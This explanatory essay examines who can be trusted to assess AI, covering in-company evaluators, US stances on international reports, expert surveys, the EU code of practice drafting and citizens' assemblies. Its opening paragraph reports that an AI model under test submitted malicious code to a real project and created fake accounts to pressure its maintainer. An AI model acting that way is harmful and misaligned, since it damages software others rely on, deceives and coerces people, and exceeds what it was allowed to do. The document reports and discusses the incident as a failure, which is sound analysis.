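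Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each assessed an incident from July 2026. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, after replaying the scenario, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm had resulted. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

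Anthropic could have disputed the method by arguing that the result had little bearing on the product it sells, because the institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute had its own interest in how the incident was explained, since people might blame its test more than the model. Both organisations treated the model's behaviour as a serious failure, which is somewhat reassuring. But neither was a disinterested outsider, and both benefit from a good working relationship.

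When a company disputes an outside tester's method, the two sides may have measured different things and both be right. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 dangerous requests with its safeguards off, and it complies with 30 (15 per cent). The developer repeats the test with the safeguards on, and the model complies with 8 (4 per cent). A school deciding whether to buy the product would need the developer's figure, because customers use the model with its safeguards on. A regulator worried about theft of the model would need the tester's figure, because thieves could remove the safeguards.

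Scientists often repeat work they take seriously, so a company that repeats an outsider's test does not necessarily distrust outsiders. It would be more suspicious if the company repeated only unflattering tests, or published its own results only when they came out better.

### Evaluators inside companies

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require outside testing of AI and evaluators working inside AI companies. A draft bill in the U.S. Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

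David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He was objecting partly to who proposed the plan, because Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would cover. Large companies can often afford to comply with a new rule more easily than small ones, so the objection deserves an answer. But it does not show that the evaluators would do a bad job, and members of Congress have proposed something similar.

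The main advantage of working inside a company is access. An evaluator there could examine a model before its release, read the records of failed tests and ask the engineers what they left out of the published results.

The main disadvantage is that evaluators may come to depend on the people they evaluate. They would work with the engineers every day, rely on them for explanations and perhaps hope to be hired by them later. Nuclear regulators in the United States have a similar problem because they station inspectors full-time at power plants, so they limit how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

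Whether closeness helps or harms trust probably depends on who can dismiss the evaluators and who decides what they publish. In Nebraska, farmers could trust the manager who brought them the government's groundwater models partly because their own elected board could fire him. If a company could dismiss evaluators at will, outsiders would have little reason to believe them when they found nothing wrong.

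Secrecy is a problem even when the government does the testing. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models for security risks before release. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reports that the link to the details later led to an error message, and then to CAISI's own website. There may be an innocent explanation, and some security findings should stay secret. But the public needs to see the terms of an agreement to know whether the evaluators are free to report bad news.

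Evaluators inside companies might also reassure only some audiences. A US senator might trust an American official working inside OpenAI over a UN panel, but a Kenyan minister might ask who was checking the company on behalf of Kenyans.

### Is this "not invented here"?

The American refusals look at first like group pride, which engineers call "not invented here". Lovelace described her country as the world leader in AI, and the United States has been building up its own testing. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says more than ten government agencies now take part in a task force on AI and national security.

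But pride does not explain the other things the United States did. The table compares it with two rival explanations.

| What the United States did | Pride in its own experts | Opposition to international rules | Dislike of warnings about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted against the UN panel | Fits | Fits | Fits only if it guessed the findings |
| Commented on drafts of the Safety Report | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
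| Declined to sign the Safety Report | Fits | Fits poorly, since the report proposes no rules | Fits |
| Endorsed the Indian summit's declaration | Fits poorly | Fits, since it is not binding | Fits, since the summit played down safety |
| Agreed to talk to China about AI incidents | Fits poorly | Fits, since it can refuse any proposal | Fits poorly |

Opposition to international rules explains the most, and American officials openly say they hold this view. Only for the Safety Report does a dislike of warnings fit better. A government that wants fast growth in AI has a reason to resist both rules and the warnings that might lead to them. Because the government gave no reason for refusing to sign, outsiders can't tell how much each attitude mattered.

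Trump's remark about "the same people" comes closest to a rejection based only on the source, because it doesn't address the evidence on AI. A poor record can be a fair reason to doubt someone, but according to Borenstein, Trump was referring to a 2018 UN report, which warned about passing 1.5 °C of warming and did not predict that everyone would be dead in 12 years. Climate scientists wrote that report, while the UN AI Panel consists mostly of AI experts.

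By contrast, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises what the panel wrote rather than who wrote it. He argues that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and compares it with earlier definitions by the OECD and the European Union. He also quotes a statement from the panel's report that he considers sensible, that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm.

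Someone who distrusts a source for a good reason should still respond to what it says. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new kind of AI agent is dangerous. She considers the UN panel alarmist, and expects it to issue a warning in 98 per cent of cases where the danger is real and in 80 per cent of cases where it is not. If the panel does issue a warning, the chance of danger becomes:

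**(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 34 per cent.**

She is right to be almost unmoved, since she expected a warning either way. But if the panel says that the agent is safe, the chance falls to:

**(0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 4 per cent.**

An official who really thinks the panel is alarmist should therefore find its reassurances very convincing. If she would ignore the panel whatever it said, she cannot be rejecting its findings because it is alarmist.

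Several organisations have described the Hugging Face incident, so it can also be used to check whether someone is rejecting a finding only because of its source. Suppose an official accepts METR's count of about 700 attacking agents, and the UN panel later publishes the same count from the same records. If she rejects the panel's count but still accepts METR's, she is objecting only to the source.

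## What say do affected communities have in assessments of AI?

Affected communities can often comment on assessments of AI, but other people usually choose the questions and make the final decisions. Some assessors consult only experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons.

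### What 272 experts can speak for

To qualify, an expert needed either two years in a relevant job, such as research at an AI laboratory or policy work in government, or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, and estimated the severity only of those they knew about. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That could mean over a million deaths, but a financial loss of $100 billion also qualified, which is less than a thousandth of what the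 world produces in a year. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with affordable precautions:

- dangerous AI capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the concentration of power

The experts thought that AI users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to these risks, and that AI developers, governments and regulators were the most responsible for dealing with them. But being vulnerable did not qualify anyone for the panel. A tenant whom an algorithm had turned down for a flat, for example, would also have needed a qualifying job or publications to join.

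The study gives a region for 211 of the experts. North America had 91 of these (43.1 per cent) and Europe 76 (36.0 per cent), while Asia had 17, Latin America and the Caribbean 3, and Africa 2 (0.9 per cent). The full group came from 37 countries, as many as the UN AI Panel's members do, so a long list of countries does not guarantee a balanced panel. Suppose all 211 had rated one risk, and both Africans put the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent while everyone else put it at 10. The average would be:

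**(2 × 60 + 209 × 10) / 211 ≈ 10.5 per cent.**

The two African experts could have had more influence than this suggests, because the others would have read their reasons before the next round. But they could not have represented a continent with nearly a fifth of the world's people.

The study is good evidence of what specialists in AI risk believe, though those who volunteered may be more worried than their colleagues. It is weaker evidence of how bad the harms would be for the people who suffer them, because the experts had to use a scale that set very different harms side by side. These are some of its entries:

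| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
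| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

On this scale, systemic discrimination can count as minor, and apartheid-like conditions rank below a loss of $100 billion. Someone who had lived under apartheid might well rank them differently. Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale from earlier ones, adjusted it after testing it with six experts, and acknowledge that entries on the same level may not be equally bad. Ranking these harms is a value judgement, as was pricing a life in the 1995 climate report.

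The choice of scale may also have affected the ranking. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when ranked by severity.

People who want assessments to be more inclusive do not always suggest how affected communities could take part. On the day the UN AI Panel published its first report, Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, called for "inclusive scientific consensus-building". In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she says this means connecting existing efforts, strengthening the institutes that test AI, and sharing research openly. These steps would help scientists in more countries, but they would not give affected people, such as nurses or tenants, a part in the work.

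### The European code of practice

The European Union consulted far more people on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It helps determine which risks companies assess, though it is not itself an assessment.

According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the EU's AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the code in private, but opened the process after public and political pressure. The European Commission counts over 1,400 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups, copyright holders and governments. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and received over 1,600 written submissions.

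All the participants in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could comment in writing, but the companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the experts in charge. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies this by calling the companies the code's "main addressees". Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. The developers were outnumbered, but they had better access to the experts.

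*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes what other participants disliked. Some represented people AI directly affects, such as writers whose books companies had used to train it.

- **Participation.** About 350 organisations had no access to the company workshops. Campaign groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, the organisers were saying that only minor changes were possible.
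- **Process.** Participants had little time to comment on drafts, and sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. In meetings they could not unmute themselves, and van der Geest said they could respond to other speakers only with emojis.
- **Information handling.** Insiders said the organisers had promised to share the minutes of the company workshops but had not done so. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later to find possible allies.

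Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its account is not neutral, and it relied partly on anonymous sources. But the Commission confirms that the company workshops took place, and MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting.

Participants did get some changes. An early proposal would in effect have required companies to filter their models' output to prevent copyright infringement. Communia (2025), which campaigns for the public's right to use creative works, feared it would harm users' rights. AI companies and campaign groups both criticised the proposal, and the experts dropped it from the second draft.

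Campaign groups had more difficulty when the companies opposed them. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and it became one in the third draft. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners protested that the draft had made checks for several harms voluntary, including violations of fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material.

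Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version of the code, according to *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews). But he and four other members complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency. They said most companies had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament about the changes. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) report in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that campaign groups and copyright holders acknowledged the improvements but were still dissatisfied.

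The companies' main advantage was that they could threaten not to sign the code, which was voluntary. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign. Affected groups could make no comparable threat. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people more time and better information than a public consultation usually does. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 replies, 177 of them from people who were willing and able to attend. They then chose the 40 by a weighted lottery, which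 partly corrected for graduates being more likely to volunteer.

The members heard from experts and two national politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI against ethical standards, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They rated the final report 10.4 out of 11 on average. But no public body had promised to act on the proposals or respond to them. The organisers describe them as a basis for further discussion.

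The assembly also shows how hard it is to find a neutral host. EPFL develops AI, and the head of its AI centre gave the introductory talk. One of the 20 proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among the possible recipients. The members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and they may have been right, since many people with no link to a university want more public research. But a sceptical reader would be easier to convince if someone else had run the event.

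In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in one of James Fishkin's deliberative polls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says they discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Colorado has since narrowed the law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes pressure from a federal executive order and a lawsuit. It is unclear whether the poll had any effect.

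Ireland has a long record of citizens' assemblies, and a parliamentary committee there has recommended one on AI. In June 2026 the committee's vice-chair was still urging the government to set it up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Like the randomly selected panel in the hospital example, even a well-run assembly may leave out the people an AI system affects most. The assembly can judge how much risk the public should accept, but assessors have to seek out people who live with a faulty system to learn what that is like.

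### Company exercises

The clearest case of public input changing an AI product involved a small change. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic used the results to train an experimental model. The next year, it added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the set it used to train its Claude 3 models. Participants could propose any principle, but Anthropic decided which ones to adopt.

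Later exercises have documented participants' opinions better than what companies did with them. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. They were more open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. The announcement quotes Cohere and Meta executives welcoming the exercise, but names no product that any of the six companies changed as a result.

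High ratings from participants do not show that they influenced the company that paid for the forum. Participants in every country gave an earlier Meta-sponsored forum on chatbots at least 8 out of 10 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024), but people can enjoy a discussion and learn a lot from it without having any influence on its sponsor.

### When affected people judge AI themselves

Some researchers have asked affected people to audit AI systems, which means testing them for harmful behaviour. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people at a conference had 30 minutes to examine four imagined systems, including one that moderates social media posts, for harms to queer communities. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that the group found anything an ordinary audit would have missed, because they did not give the same systems to technical auditors.

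*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops in which educators in Hawai'i helped design tools for auditing AI. Local circumstances affected which outputs worried them and which tools they wanted. If that is true elsewhere, an assessor who uses the same list of harms everywhere will miss some that matter locally.

Both studies were trials of a method, so they show less about how people judge an official assessment than a system already in use does. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an algorithm to score families when someone reports possible abuse or neglect to its child welfare hotline. The county commissioned an outside ethical review and two evaluations, and said that community engagement had been a priority throughout. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) checks this claim against the county's documents. The outsiders named in the process evaluation included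 service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not the parents whom the algorithm scores.

These professionals may have known a lot about the families, but their interests were different. A judge might want to know whether the score is accurate, while a mother might ask why the county should score her at all. According to the paper, the county's process filtered out this more basic objection before participation began, and the official documents show no sign that anyone had considered or rejected what affected families told researchers in a 2019 study. That study came out three years after the county introduced the algorithm, too late to influence the original design, but the county could have asked families similar questions earlier and could have responded to the study afterwards.

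Private developers also tend to leave these people out. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports a survey in which 32 per cent of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people. Developers who expected to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it.

### Does consultation only lend approval?

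In 2020, the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make its work look legitimate but gives them no power over it. They also pointed out that taking part is work, and that organisations often benefit from it without paying for or acknowledging it.

The European code shows why the charge is plausible. When the Commission published the final version, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen urged companies to sign, saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." Those stakeholders included groups that had spent months objecting to the text. One campaigner had already told Corporate Europe Observatory, "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it," but also feared that the code would be even weaker if the campaigners left.

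The main reply is that even limited input can reveal harms the experts missed. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that talking to people outside the company can expose developers' mistaken assumptions and uncover bad effects before anyone builds or releases a system.

This reply and the charge can both be true. A consultation can produce new knowledge, and an agency can still use the consultation for show, as Sloane and her colleagues feared. Suppose technical auditors find 20 faults in a system that decides benefit claims, and a group of claimants finds eight, including three that the auditors missed. The agency fixes most of the faults the auditors found but none of those three, and then announces that it designed the system together with claimants.

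Outsiders can tell the difference only if they can see what happened to each suggestion. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that would record what people contributed and what influence it had. The claimants could use it to point to the three faults and ask why they were still there. It would be less useful to the mother in Allegheny County, because a record of suggestions for improving an algorithm may have no place for a suggestion to stop using it. Organisers would have to say at the start whether that option was open.

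### Speed, difficulty and secrecy

Even organisers who want to share power face practical problems. AI changes quickly, so a slow consultation may end after the system has been replaced, but short deadlines favour organisations with large staffs. In the European process, many campaign groups had only one or two people to follow everything. Some participants praised its openness but told Chatham House (*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025) that the speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. A permanent citizens' assembly, which the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends for Britain, would at least save organisers the time they now spend recruiting and briefing new people.

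Technical difficulty can also discourage people from taking part. The Swiss organisers thought it was one reason only about a tenth of the people they wrote to replied. But how much expertise people need depends on the question. A claimant doesn't need to know how the algorithm works to explain what happens to her family when a payment stops by mistake.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because companies rarely let outsiders examine unreleased models or internal test results. Community auditors can work with imagined systems, as the group in *Queering the Audits* did, but a company can reply that its product is different. The company could instead show confidential material to a few community members who promise not to disclose it. Those members could check the real system but not discuss what they saw with the people they were supposed to represent.

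Assessors can avoid part of this problem by consulting affected communities before the testing starts. A community does not need to see any secrets to say which harms the testers should look for, or whether it considers systemic discrimination worse than a financial loss. The testers could then publish the community's list and report which items they tested, which they did not, and why.
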